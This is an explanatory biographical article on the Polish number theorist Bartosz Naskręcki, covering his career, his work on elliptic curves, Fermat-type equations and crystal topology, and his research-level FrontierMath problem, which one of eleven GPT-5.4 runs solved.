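# The career of Bartosz Naskręcki, from arithmetic geometry to the evaluation of AI

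## What are Bartosz Naskręcki's training and career?

Bartosz Naskręcki is a Polish number theorist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań (AMU), where he is also a vice-dean of the mathematics and computer science faculty. People outside number theory know him mainly for writing one of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI systems, and for answering Polish journalists' questions about what progress in AI means for mathematics. *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026), from Nauka w Polsce, the Polish Press Agency's science service, is a typical article of this kind.

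Naskręcki works in arithmetic geometry, which studies the whole-number and fractional solutions of equations through the geometry of the shapes the equations define. Much of his work concerns the rational points of elliptic curves. A rational point is one whose coordinates are all whole numbers or fractions. An elliptic curve is a smooth curve with an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, whose points can be added by a geometric rule. The straight line through two points meets the curve again at a third point, and the reflection of that third point in the horizontal axis is their sum. To add a point to itself, one uses the tangent line at that point instead.

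Naskręcki's doctoral thesis, *Rangi w rodzinach krzywych eliptycznych i formy modularne* (2014), gives the example of the curve y² = x(x − 9)(x − 16). The numbers 9 and 16 are the squares of the two shorter sides of the right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The point (18, −18) lies on the curve, since 18 × 9 × 2 = 324 = 18². Adding this point to itself gives (25, 60), and adding it once more gives a point whose first coordinate is 5202/49. The sums never repeat, however long one continues, so the point is said to have infinite order. The points (9, 0) and (16, 0) have finite order, because adding either one to itself gives the zero of this arithmetic, a "point at infinity" where vertical lines meet.

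Every rational point on this curve is a combination of those three points. The rank of an elliptic curve is the number of independent points of infinite order needed, along with the finitely many points of finite order, to generate all its rational points. This curve therefore has rank 1. Louis Mordell proved that a finite number of generators is always enough. Finding how many a given curve needs is much harder, and Naskręcki described it in his thesis as an unresolved problem.

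The English title of the thesis is "Ranks in families of elliptic curves and modular forms". An equation with letters in place of some numbers, for example a² and b² in place of 9 and 16, describes a family of curves. One can then ask how the rank changes as the letters take different values. Modular forms are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable, and their coefficients carry information about whole numbers. The modularity theorem of Andrew Wiles and others connects the two subjects by attaching a modular form to every elliptic curve over the rational numbers.

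### Education in Poznań

Naskręcki attended a Poznań secondary school with a mathematics and computing profile and entered AMU in 2005. According to an early CV, he won a third prize (2007) and an honourable mention (2008) at the International Mathematics Competition in Blagoevgrad, Bulgaria, and received ministry scholarships in three consecutive years. He completed his master's degree in June 2010 with a thesis titled "On a certain diophantine equation", meaning an equation for which only whole-number or rational solutions count. Wojciech Gajda supervised both his master's thesis and his doctorate. The university gave Naskręcki its medal for outstanding graduates in 2010, and he earned a distinction in the Józef Marcinkiewicz competition, which the Polish Mathematical Society runs for the best student paper in mathematics.

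Naskręcki worked on his doctorate from 2010 to 2014, on a scholarship with European Union funding. In 2011 alone he went to schools and workshops in Berkeley, Trieste, Mainz and Heidelberg. From 2013 to 2015 he also led a project on modular forms and the ranks of elliptic curves, funded by PRELUDIUM, a Polish National Science Centre grant scheme for researchers who do not yet have a doctorate. In October 2013 the AMU Foundation chose him for one of its 16 scholarships, from 80 applications across 13 faculties, according to *Informator Wydziałowy* (2013), the bulletin of AMU's mathematics and computer science faculty. The same issue lists his doctoral examinations in number theory, the history of mathematics and English.

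The thesis, written in Polish, entered the university's repository on 12 May 2014. Besides Gajda, Naskręcki thanked Gabor Wiese and Remke Kloosterman for a particular contribution to it. The Polish Mathematical Society awarded him its Young Mathematicians Prize in 2014. He does not say which work the prize was for.

### Posts in Poland, Germany and Britain

On 18 June 2014, five weeks after the thesis reached the repository, the faculty council ranked eight candidates for an assistant professorship and placed Naskręcki joint first with Marek Kaluba (Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM, *Informator Wydziałowy*, 2014). Naskręcki has held the post since October 2014.

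The position in Poznań overlaps with two jobs abroad that Naskręcki lists in a more recent CV: a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Bayreuth in Germany from 2014 to 2016 and a research associateship at the University of Bristol from 2016 to 2017. He does not explain how they fitted together. His teaching record shows three exercise classes at AMU in the winter of 2014–2015, first-year tutorials at Bristol in the winter of 2016–2017, and a current run of AMU courses that began in 2017. This would fit a home post with leave for research abroad, which is common among European academics, though the terms of any leave are inferred.

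On 13 March 2017, while at the University of Bristol, Naskręcki won the bronze award in mathematics at STEM for Britain, a competition at the House of Commons in which early-career researchers present posters on their work to members of Parliament. His research was on the generalized Fermat conjecture, which extends Fermat's Last Theorem to equations x^p + y^q = z^r whose three exponents may differ. He received £1,000 and competed against 29 other shortlisted researchers, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol researcher strikes bronze for maths research*. The London Mathematical Society's *Mathematicians present research in Parliament* reports that the gold and silver awards went to work on cancer modelling and stem cells, so his was the only pure mathematics among the three winners.

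From 2022 to 2024 Naskręcki was a visiting assistant professor at the Dioscuri Centre in Topological Data Analysis in Warsaw, part of the mathematics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, and topological data analysis uses such features to find structure in data. Naskręcki was already applying topology to crystals with the crystallographers Zbigniew Dauter and Mariusz Jaskólski. In 2021 AMU's rector had awarded a grant of 20,000 złoty to develop crystallographic methods. Naskręcki also continued with number theory while in Warsaw. In those years he lectured on elliptic curves in Milan, Dubrovnik, Łódź and Vienna, and on crystals in Będlewo and Madrid.

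The crystal work won the Crystallography Diamonds, an honorary award from the crystallography committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences. Naskręcki reports receiving it for both 2022 and 2023, in the category of theory, methodology and teaching. The Academy's mathematics institute, IMPAN, lists the 2023 award among its staff's honours and describes it as a prize for the best crystallographic works by Polish authors.

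Naskręcki became vice-dean on 1 October 2024. The faculty's scientific council had voted on candidates on 20 September, and the rector, Bogumiła Kaniewska, appointed him ten days later for a term ending on 30 September 2028. He is responsible for development and international cooperation, according to Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM's *Informator Wydziałowy* (2024). By December he sat on the committee that selects participants for Erasmus+, the European exchange programme, as Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM noted. He probably already had administrative experience, since an autumn 2024 bulletin from Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM (2024) lists him among heads of study programmes and faculty representatives who received awards from the dean.

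Naskręcki is also a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw, part of the Warsaw University of Technology. The centre works on making AI systems transparent, controllable and verifiable. It started operating on 1 June 2025 under the direction of Przemysław Biecek, according to the university, and was formally inaugurated on 7 October. Nearly 30 million złoty of European money paid for the launch, according to the Foundation for Polish Science's *Centre for Credible AI* (2025). Naskręcki joined between June 2025 and September 2026, when Nauka w Polsce gave both his affiliations. The Centre for Credible AI's *Our team* lists his areas as generative models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and formal methods in mathematics and programming, which express arguments in a language strict enough for a computer to check.

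### Computers before and after deep learning

Naskręcki did early work related to that last specialty while he was still a student. In 2008, he used Mathematica, a program that handles formulas as well as numbers, to co-write interactive calculus lessons for AMU's computer science programme. He also made four small applets for the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, an online library of interactive illustrations. Three concern physics: a damped pendulum, an oscillator with resonance, and work done in an inverse-square field. The fourth compares standard ways of approximating an integral.

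In September 2010, Naskręcki gave a talk titled "A computer can do more than the mathematician?" at a workshop for young mathematicians in Kraków on logic and the foundations of mathematics. The talk is weak evidence that he foresaw his later work on AI, because his answer isn't clear from the title and his talks at the same series of workshops ranged widely, from cryptography in 2008 to random processes in 2009 and sphere packings in 2011.

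Part of Naskręcki's doctoral thesis concerns congruences between modular forms, in which the coefficients of two different forms leave the same remainders on division by some number. A single congruence may be a coincidence of small numbers or an instance of a general law, and a large collection of examples helps to tell which. He therefore wrote algorithms to search for congruences, ran them in MAGMA, a software package for algebra and number theory, and catalogued the results in a database that he offered to anyone who asked. He later said that other researchers used it to check auxiliary claims of their own.

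In 2016 he contributed to a much larger catalogue, the L-functions and Modular Forms Database, a public website where number theorists can look up elliptic curves, modular forms and related objects and their computed properties. Naskręcki worked with Samuele Anni and Anna Medvedovsky on the section on mod ℓ modular forms, which keep only the remainders of the coefficients after division by a prime ℓ. A year later he taught an introduction to computer algebra at an autumn school in Izmir, Turkey. His home page has sections for MAGMA files and code repositories, and at least one of his research papers comes with its code.

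He brought the same habits to course materials. Around 2021 he edited teaching notebooks for AITECH, a project at AMU, using an automated conversion procedure that produced about 2,000 pages. These Jupyter notebooks combine text and formulas with code the reader can run. In 2022 a teaching grant of 55,000 złoty supported a complete set of such notebooks for an introductory mathematics course for computer science students.

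Naskręcki's 2024 university research grant, "AI-Driven Insights: Deep Learning and Generative Techniques in Mathematical Research", is the first project in his CV to use AI as a tool for mathematical research, and it marks a change of method. A package like MAGMA carries out exact procedures that a mathematician has chosen, and apart from bugs its output is as reliable as the procedure. A deep-learning system instead learns patterns from examples, and its suggestions may be valuable or wrong, so someone has to check them. The grant predates the Centre for Credible AI, so his interest in AI began before his job there.

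### Teaching and popularization

Naskręcki's teaching has moved in a similar direction. As a doctoral student he led exercise classes in linear algebra and Galois theory, the study of symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations. Since 2017 his courses at AMU have included logic and set theory, computer algebra systems, cryptography, cryptanalysis, topological data analysis, intellectual property protection, and the mathematical foundations of machine learning and cybersecurity.

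Apart from the debate about AI, Naskręcki's outreach beyond mathematics has mostly been to other scientists. In 2022 Naskręcki, Dauter and Jaskólski published an article in the *Journal of Applied Crystallography* on teaching topology to crystallographers. It starts from the Euler characteristic, which for a solid such as a cube is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). In 2025 the three published an article on periodic arrangements of closely packed spheres, the subject of Naskręcki's 2011 talk in Kraków, in *ChemTexts*, a journal of teaching texts for chemists.

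Naskręcki's one well-documented event for general audiences is the poster at the House of Commons, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *STEM for Britain 2017* (2017) classes as public engagement. The talks he selects for his CVs are lectures to mathematicians, students and other scientists, and include no school visits or popular lectures.

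## What is Naskręcki's mathematical research about?

In his papers on elliptic curves, Naskręcki has studied how the rank varies within a family of curves, helped to solve an equation related to Fermat's, and examined the prime numbers that appear when one repeatedly adds a point to itself. His papers on crystals are separate from this work and use more elementary mathematics.

### Ranks in families of elliptic curves

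The curve y² = x(x − 9)(x − 16) from the thesis belongs to the family y² = x(x − a²)(x − b²), which has one member for each Pythagorean triple (whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c²). Naskręcki (2012) asked what rank a typical member has in *Mordell-Weil ranks of families of elliptic curves associated to Pythagorean triples*, published in *Acta Arithmetica* in 2013.

Every member contains the point (c², abc). If x = c², then x − a² = b² and x − b² = a², so the right-hand side is a²b²c² = (abc)². For the triple (3, 4, 5) the point is (25, 60), since 25 × 16 × 9 = 3600 = 60². Earlier work had shown that this point always has infinite order, so the rank is at least 1.

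An upper bound is harder to find, because individual members differ a good deal and some have rank 6. Naskręcki therefore looked at points whose coordinates are given by a single formula across the whole family. Up to scaling, every triple comes from one number t, through a = t² − 1, b = 2t and c = t² + 1. For example, t = 2 gives (3, 4, 5). The family then has the equation y² = x(x − (t² − 1)²)(x − 4t²).

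If t is treated as a third coordinate alongside x and y, this equation describes a surface, and each value of t gives one slice, an elliptic curve. A formula that gives a point on every slice traces a curve across the surface. The number of independent points in the family therefore depends on the number of independent curves on the surface, and the surface's geometry limits how many such curves there can be.

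The Shioda–Tate formula, named after Tetsuji Shioda and John Tate, links the rank to the number of independent curves on the surface. That number is 2, plus a contribution from broken slices, plus the rank. The 2 comes from an ordinary slice and the curve that the zero points trace. A slice breaks into pieces wherever the equation stops defining an elliptic curve. Here it breaks into four pieces at each of t = 0, 1, −1 and infinity, and into two pieces at each of four other values. One piece of each broken slice adds nothing new, so the contribution is 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 16, and the total is 18 plus the rank.

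This surface is a K3 surface, which is in several respects the two-dimensional counterpart of an elliptic curve. In this setting, a K3 surface has at most 20 independent curves, so the rank of the family is at most 2. Naskręcki wrote down two independent points, so the rank is exactly 2. One of the points involves √−2, and the rank is 1 if only rational coefficients are allowed. The rational point has first coordinate 2(t − 1)². At t = 2 it is (2, 14), and doubling it gives (25, 60) up to sign.

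This bound applies to formulas that work for the whole family, so it does not contradict the existence of single curves with rank 6. Subfamilies can also have a higher rank, and the paper's main theorem describes one. Its curves come from the triples (P² − Q², 2PQ, P² + Q²), where P/Q is 2pq/(p² + 5q²) in lowest terms and p and q are whole numbers. For example, p = 2 and q = 1 give P/Q = 4/9 and, ignoring a minus sign, the triple (65, 72, 97). The corresponding curve contains the independent points (4050, 28350) and (5265, 21060), so its rank is at least 2.

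The same holds for all but finitely many curves in the subfamily, counting curves that differ only by a change of coordinates as one. One exception is p = q = 1, which leads back to the triple (3, 4, 5). For that triple, the theorem's two formulas give the same point up to sign, and the rank is only 1.

The surface for this subfamily is more complicated than a K3 surface, and the Shioda–Tate formula alone shows only that the subfamily's rank is at most 6. To determine the rank, Naskręcki followed a method of Ronald van Luijk and Remke Kloosterman, which compares a surface with its versions modulo prime numbers. He first split the rank into three parts, each belonging to a simpler surface. The original family contributes 2 to the rank.

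He counted points on the second surface over finite number systems, finding 604 over the system with 17 elements and 6,977,057,176 over the one with 17⁴. From four of these counts he computed a polynomial whose roots limit the number of independent curves, which showed that this part of the rank is 0. The third surface has 20 independent curves modulo 11 and modulo 17. If the original surface also had 20, the two reductions would have the same value of a certain invariant, up to a square factor, but they do not. The original therefore has at most 19, which makes the last part of the rank 1. The total rank is 3, or 2 over the rational numbers.

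Two later papers widen the family. In *Mordell-Weil ranks of families of elliptic curves parametrized by binary quadratic forms*, Naskręcki (2016) replaced a² + b² = c² with relations with other coefficients and found an infinite family with rank at least 3. In *Distribution of Mordell-Weil ranks of families of elliptic curves*, Naskręcki (2016) started from a more symmetric form of the equation, y² = (x + a²)(x + b²)(x + c²). For (3, 4, 5) this is y² = (x + 9)(x + 16)(x + 25), and the point (25, 60) moves to (0, 60). Multiplying the three squares by constants gives a larger collection of families. Their ranks run from 2 to 6 when the coefficients need not be rational, and Naskręcki worked out which constants give which rank.

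Naskręcki considers a paper he wrote with Julie Desjardins the strongest application of his work on ranks. It concerns the surfaces y² = x³ + Am⁶ + Bn⁶ and gives new examples where no finite collection of curves on the surface contains all the rational points.

### The equation x² + y³ = zⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. An equation with three different exponents may have a few solutions. Since 3² + (−2)³ = 9 − 8 = 1 and 1ⁿ = 1, the numbers 3, −2 and 1 solve x² + y³ = zⁿ for every n. Isolated larger solutions also exist, such as 13² + 7³ = 2⁹ and 21063928² + (−76271)³ = 17⁷.

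The generalized Fermat conjecture implies that for n ≥ 6 the equation with exponents 2, 3 and n has only a short list of known solutions, leaving aside those that contain a zero or a common factor. Mathematicians had confirmed this for n = 6 to 10 and n = 15. Freitas, Naskręcki and Stoll took up n = 11, the smallest open case, in *The generalized Fermat equation with exponents 2, 3, n* (2017), which *Compositio Mathematica* published in 2020. Naskręcki calls the paper the most important of his listed works and says it was only the second time anyone had applied the modular method to an equation with three different exponents.

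The modular method, which was used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starts by supposing that the equation a² + b³ = cᵖ has a solution, where p is a prime. It then uses that solution to build the elliptic curve y² = x³ + 3bx − 2a, called a Frey curve. The curve's discriminant, a number whose prime factors show where the curve degenerates, is −12³cᵖ. Every prime other than 2 and 3 therefore divides the discriminant to a power that is a multiple of p, which is very unusual for an elliptic curve.

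The modularity theorem attaches a modular form to the Frey curve. A second theorem, level lowering, then uses the curve's unusual discriminant to find a much simpler form that matches the curve in the behaviour of its points of order p. For Fermat's Last Theorem, no such form exists, and this contradiction completes the proof. For x² + y³ = zᵖ with p ≥ 11, Freitas and colleagues showed that the Frey curve must match one of seven elliptic curves, up to a simple rescaling.

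Those seven curves cannot all be ruled out, because some of them come from actual solutions. The solution (3, −2, 1) has the Frey curve y² = x³ − 6x − 6. A permitted rescaling, which multiplies the last two coefficients by 4 and −8, turns this into y² = x³ − 24x + 48, one of the seven. The trivial solutions 1² + 0³ = 1 and 0² + 1³ = 1 lead to two more. So instead of deriving a contradiction, one has to find every solution that belongs to each of the seven curves.

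For this, Freitas and colleagues used modular curves, on which each point represents an elliptic curve. Each of the seven candidates has two modular curves, because a match between points of order p may or may not preserve an extra structure called the Weil pairing. That gives 14 curves to search for rational points. The paper's new criteria, based on the Frey curve's behaviour at the primes 2 and 3, rule out some of them. The number left depends on the remainder when p is divided by 24, and for p = 11 it is eight.

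Each of these eight curves has genus 26, compared with 1 for an elliptic curve, and no direct method for finding all rational points works at such a high genus. Three of them come from elliptic curves with extra symmetries, and a separate argument shows that they give only trivial solutions. For the other five, Naskręcki and his coauthors mapped the unknown points to a simpler modular curve, X₀(11), which is an elliptic curve. The drawback is that the coordinates of the new points are no longer rational and lie in larger number systems of degree 12.

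David Zureick-Brown had tried a similar approach in 2006, but it requires generators for the points of X₀(11) over those number systems, and he could not find enough of them. Stoll had since developed Selmer group Chabauty, a method that does not need the generators. It uses the Selmer group, a finite, computable object that restricts what such points can look like, and compares it with the points' behaviour at the prime 2. The only solutions left are the trivial ones and (±3, −2, 1).

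The result for n = 11 depends on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a large class of functions that was unproved when the paper appeared. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis covers only one of these functions and would not be enough. The proof needs the conjecture to guarantee that the class groups of five number systems of degree 36 were computed correctly. These groups measure how far unique factorization fails in each system. A finite calculation could in principle replace the assumption, but it would have taken too long with the software available. *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over rational numbers. II* (2025) lists the solved exponents as 6 to 10 and 15, probably leaving out 11 because of this condition. Its list of earlier results does not depend on the disputed theory behind the paper's own method.

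Every whole number from 6 upwards is a multiple of 6, 8, 9, 10, 15, 25 or a prime of at least 7, so after n = 11 the open cases that matter are 25 and the primes from 13 on. Freitas and colleagues also obtained partial results for 13 and reported that they were working on 25.

### Elliptic divisibility sequences

On the curve y² = x(x − 9)(x − 16), the third multiple of the point P = (18, −18) has first coordinate 5202/49. The denominator is 7², and the first coordinate of every multiple of P likewise has a square denominator. The square roots of these denominators form a sequence of whole numbers called an elliptic divisibility sequence.

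| Multiple of P | Term of the sequence | Prime factors that are new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 120 = 2³ × 3 × 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 3977 = 41 × 97 | 41, 97 |
| 6 | 128639 = 7 × 17 × 23 × 47 | 17, 23, 47 |

The name comes from the rule that if m divides n, then the mth term divides the nth. The third term, 7, therefore divides the sixth. The rule also holds for the Fibonacci numbers. A prime that divides a term but no earlier term is a primitive divisor of that term. In the table, every term from the third on has at least one primitive divisor.

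A Zsigmondy bound is a position in the sequence after which every term has a primitive divisor. It is named after Karl Zsigmondy, who studied sequences such as 2ⁿ − 1. The sixth term of that sequence, 63 = 3² × 7, has no primitive divisor because 3 and 7 already divide earlier terms. Joseph Silverman proved that a bound exists for each elliptic divisibility sequence over the whole numbers. A uniform bound, one position that works for many curves and points at once, is much harder to find.

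Naskręcki studies this question over function fields, where polynomials in t take the place of whole numbers and polynomials that cannot be factored take the place of primes. The usual argument compares degrees. The degree of the nth term grows roughly like n² times the height of the point, a number that measures the point's complexity. If the term had no primitive divisor, all its factors would come from earlier terms, and for large n those factors do not supply a high enough degree. Making the bound uniform requires height estimates that hold for many curves at once.

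According to Naskręcki, his 2016 paper *Divisibility sequences of polynomials and heights estimates* proved the first known uniform bound that works for most elliptic curves with a chosen point, a result he describes as a breakthrough. In 2020 he and Marco Streng looked for the smallest possible bounds for curves whose j-invariant, a number that classifies elliptic curves by shape, does not vary with t. A later paper with Matteo Verzobio gives formulas for the common factors that cancel when one computes multiples of a point. *Divisibility Sequences Related to Abelian Varieties Isogenous to a Power* (Barańczuk, Naskręcki and Verzobio, 2026) relates certain sequences on abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, to the elliptic sequences.

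### Counting in crystals

The papers with Zbigniew Dauter and Mariusz Jaskólski deal with solids that fill space in a repeating pattern, as the cells of a crystal do. A single cube has Euler characteristic 2. In a stack of cubes, neighbours share corners, edges and faces, so only a fraction of each is counted for any one cube. A cube's 8 corners, each shared by 8 cubes, count as 1. Its 12 edges, each shared by 4 cubes, count as 3, and its 6 faces, each shared by 2, also count as 3. Including the cube itself as the last term, the alternating sum is 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0.

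The answer is the same for other space-filling solids. The truncated octahedron has 24 corners, each shared by four cells; 36 edges, each shared by three; and 14 faces, each shared by two. The sum is 6 − 12 + 7 − 1 = 0.

A large block with n cubes along each side shows why. It has (n + 1)³ corners, 3n(n + 1)² edges, 3n²(n + 1) faces and n³ cubes, and the alternating sum of these counts is 1 for every n. Divided by the number of cubes, this sum approaches 0 as the block grows, while the four counts per cube approach 1, 3, 3 and 1.

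In 2021 the three authors published two general proofs in *Acta Crystallographica*. One is arithmetic, and the other uses orbifolds, spaces formed by treating all points related by a crystal's symmetries as one point. A 2025 paper, also with Jakub Malinowski, studies how the counts grow as a periodic pattern extends. Naskręcki sees strong potential for applications in crystallography and chemistry but doesn't name a specific application.

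### K3 surfaces and moments

In 2020 Naskręcki, Marco Besier, Dino Festi and Michael Harrison studied a K3 surface that comes from particle physics rather than from families of Pythagorean triples. In Drell–Yan scattering, a quark and an antiquark from two colliding particles annihilate and produce a pair of leptons, such as an electron and a positron. Precise predictions require integrals that contain square roots, and physicists look for a substitution that removes the roots. The roots in one of these integrals define a K3 surface, so no substitution by rational functions can remove them.

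Naskręcki and Matija Kazalicki wrote *Diophantine triples and K3 surfaces* (2021). A Diophantine triple is a set of three numbers in which the product of any two is one less than a square. An example is 1, 3 and 8, whose products 3, 8 and 24 are one less than 4, 9 and 25. Triples whose three numbers have a given product (24 in this example) correspond to points on a surface, which in general is a K3 surface.

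In another paper, Kazalicki and Naskręcki studied the bias conjecture for families of elliptic curves called cubic pencils, which mix two cubic equations in varying proportions. The number of points on an elliptic curve modulo a prime p is close to p + 1. Modulo 5, for instance, the curve y² = x(x − 9)(x − 16) has 8 points, including the point at infinity, which is 2 more than 5 + 1. The second moment of a family is the sum of the squares of these differences over all its members. Its main term is well understood, and the bias conjecture says that the corrections to it are negative on average.

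Several of Naskręcki's recent publications go back some years. The paper on cubic pencils first circulated in 2020 and the one on abelian varieties in 2023. A survey of surfaces, written with Piotr Pokora, first circulated in December 2024 and came out in 2026. Computers play a large part in the work on ranks and on x² + y³ = zⁿ, but the software was MAGMA, as in his thesis. No title on his publication list, which runs to 2025, refers to AI or machine learning, despite his 2024 grant.

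## How did Naskręcki come to write a problem for testing AI, and what did the tests show?

Naskręcki wrote his problem for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2025. Epoch AI, the non-profit research group that runs the benchmark, keeps nearly all of its problems unpublished so that they are unlikely to appear in models' training data. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became the first model to solve Naskręcki's problem, in one run out of eleven.

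### FrontierMath and its funding

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, which left 290 and 48 for testing.

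A computer checks the answers. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model may reason at length and run short Python programs before it submits a function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Only the answer is scored, so a model can earn the point with a method the problem's author did not intend. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not planned for.

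OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and it commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It acknowledged that many of them had not known this, and promised to inform future contributors before they took part. Naskręcki contributed to the later Tier 4, and Epoch AI named OpenAI as a sponsor on the website for that year's contributor meeting.

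OpenAI can also see much of the benchmark. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems. The other 20 are held-out problems, whose statements and solutions Epoch AI has not given to OpenAI.

### The invitation and the Berkeley meeting

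Naskręcki described his part in the project in *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*, an interview with Science in Poland, the English edition of Nauka w Polsce. He said he was invited to prepare a problem, but did not say who invited him. The problem had to be completely new, with no solution online, and its answer had to be a very large number so that a model could not guess it.

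Epoch AI completed Tier 4 at a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Participants were to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, then make it harder for AI with help from colleagues in neighbouring fields. The five judges listed in Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* included Ken Ono for number theory and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry. According to an article from AMU in Research in Poland (2025), Naskręcki worked alongside both, and was the only Pole in a team of 30 mathematicians and one of five from Europe.

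The participants worked in groups of six and tried their problems on OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. An author earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and communicated through the messaging app Signal, because ordinary email might end up in a model's training data. Naskręcki said they tested the models in incognito mode for a similar reason. Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025) adds that they tested fragments of problems and rejected many proposals because a model found the right approach too quickly.

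Ono lost a problem this way when o4-mini solved a question that he considered suitable for a doctoral student. The model searched the literature, solved a simpler version of the question, and reached a correct solution in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

Such trials were necessary because mathematicians could not predict which problems would be difficult for a model. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview recorded at the meeting, Ono said a survey had shown that the participants were "not very good" at predicting this. Ono's later account of o4-mini, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), is more measured than the magazine report. He recalled that it might get a research-level problem wrong but would still refer to the right papers and discuss them correctly.

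Choosing problems that current models fail also makes the first scores low. Research in Poland reported that o4-mini, the best model tested, had solved 6.3% of 350 problems, and presented this as evidence that AI was far from mastering mathematics. That figure almost certainly refers only to Tier 4, where solving three of 48 problems gives 6.25%. On the easier tiers, o4-mini solved around 20% of the problems, according to Scientific American.

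Epoch AI hired Naskręcki again that summer, along with the mathematician Greta Panova, to try out Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Naskręcki praised the model's literature searches. Grok 4 did well, for instance, at organizing the literature on finding the points of an elliptic curve over a function field, the kind of calculation he had done for families of curves in his own papers. But he found its proofs "full of gaps" and warned that a convincing but false proof could waste a lot of a mathematician's time.

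### What is public about the problem

The problem is still in use as a test, so Naskręcki cannot publish it. He told Science in Poland that his solution fills 13 dense pages and called the problem "essentially my buried scientific work", meaning unpublished research. The problem is in arithmetic algebraic geometry, and solving it requires finding the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. This description would fit several of his research topics, including the sums over families of elliptic curves in his work with Kazalicki.

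The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the problem took nearly 20 years to design. The number comes from Naskręcki's post on X on 5 March 2026 about a task he had "curated for about 20 years". He must have meant the mathematics behind it, since Epoch AI did not begin Tier 4 until 2025. Twenty years earlier he was just starting his degree at AMU. Polskie Radio reported 15 years of research.

### The eleven runs of GPT-5.4

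Epoch AI tested two versions of GPT-5.4 before its release and published the results in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, the stronger version, scored 38% on Tier 4 but did not solve Naskręcki's problem. The standard GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, also failed to solve it in its first evaluation. Epoch AI then ran the standard version ten more times on all of Tier 4 to see how many problems it could solve at least once. One of these runs solved Naskręcki's problem, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

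Each run started from scratch, with no memory of the others, though some retellings say the model succeeded "on the 11th attempt", as if it had learned from ten failures. The number 11 probably comes from Naskręcki, who labelled the failed runs 1 to 10 and the successful one "Final", and called it "run 11" on X. The ten failures were the first evaluation and nine of the ten further runs.

One success in eleven runs is a rate of about 9%. With so few runs the true rate could be very different, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends from roughly 0.2% to 41%. If the true rate were at either end of that range, a result at least this extreme would occur only about 2.5% of the time. At 9% per run, ten runs would produce at least one success about 61% of the time (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61), so a single success in the ten further runs is not surprising.

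The 9% estimate is probably too high, because people noticed this problem only after a run had succeeded. By the end of the tests, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once, including two that no earlier model had solved. Earlier models had therefore left 30 problems unsolved, and GPT-5.4 then attempted each of those ten times. With that many attempts, an occasional success is likely even if the chance on any one problem is small.

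Epoch AI had also raised its limit on tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write, since Naskręcki wrote the problem. The limit went from 100,000 to a million in November 2025 because models kept running out. Each of the eleven runs used more than about 100,000 tokens for reasoning, so GPT-5.4 would probably not have finished under the old limit. But when Epoch AI retested several leading models under the new limit, none solved the problem.

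### Naskręcki's analysis of the runs

Epoch AI sent Naskręcki reports on all eleven runs. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to produce a short document comparing them with his own solution, and Epoch AI approved it for publication. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* divides the solution into seven steps and describes each only in general terms. The table shows how many runs completed, partly completed or missed each step.

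| Step in the solution | Completed | Partial | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a relevant lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Compute a key numerical invariant | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Recognize that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Express the count through the auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Determine which subsets meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
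| Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

All the runs began in much the same way, with GPT-5.4 identifying an algebraic structure, trying small cases by brute force and working out how two natural ways of counting solutions were related. This took 20–30% of its tokens, after which the runs diverged. The best of the failed runs completed four steps and parts of two more, but missed the symmetry. Naskręcki calls this pattern a "last-mile problem", because the model often found most of the ideas but could not combine them into a correct calculation.

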